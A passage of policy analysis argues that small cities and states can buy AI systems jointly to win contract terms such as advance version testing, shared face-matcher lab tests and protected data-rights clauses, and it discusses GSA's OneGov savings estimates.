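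Some terms need a larger buyer because the supplier has to make a one-time investment before it can offer them to anyone. Suppose a developer would have to spend 2 million on an interface that lets customers test new versions in advance. The port city pays 100,000 a year for its assistant. If the developer keeps a fifth of that as profit, it earns 100,000 from the city over five years, so it would refuse the city's request. Twenty cities of the same size, buying together, would bring in enough to cover the cost. If the American government has already made the developer build such an interface, the money is already spent, and one city can reasonably ask for the same access. Copying the GSA's tests and notice periods may therefore achieve more than drafting better ones that no supplier has agreed to.

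Buying together also lets small states share the work of testing. A group of cities using the same face matcher at the same threshold could pay for one laboratory test on several hundred thousand faces, and each could then run a smaller trial on its own cameras.

Joint purchasing is better known for lowering prices than for improving contract terms. Robles (2026), in *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B*, reports GSA's estimate of what its OneGov deals have saved. That estimate depends on what agencies would otherwise have paid, and very low introductory prices may make the savings look larger than they will be after renewal. Better terms may matter more than lower prices to a small buyer, but they are easy to lose. The March draft let an agency and a supplier agree to change the paragraphs on data rights, privacy, portability and notice of changes for a single order, so an agency in a hurry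 could have quickly given up terms that GSA had spent months negotiating. A group of small states could prevent this by allowing a member to add protections to the joint contract on its own, but to remove one only with the group's consent.
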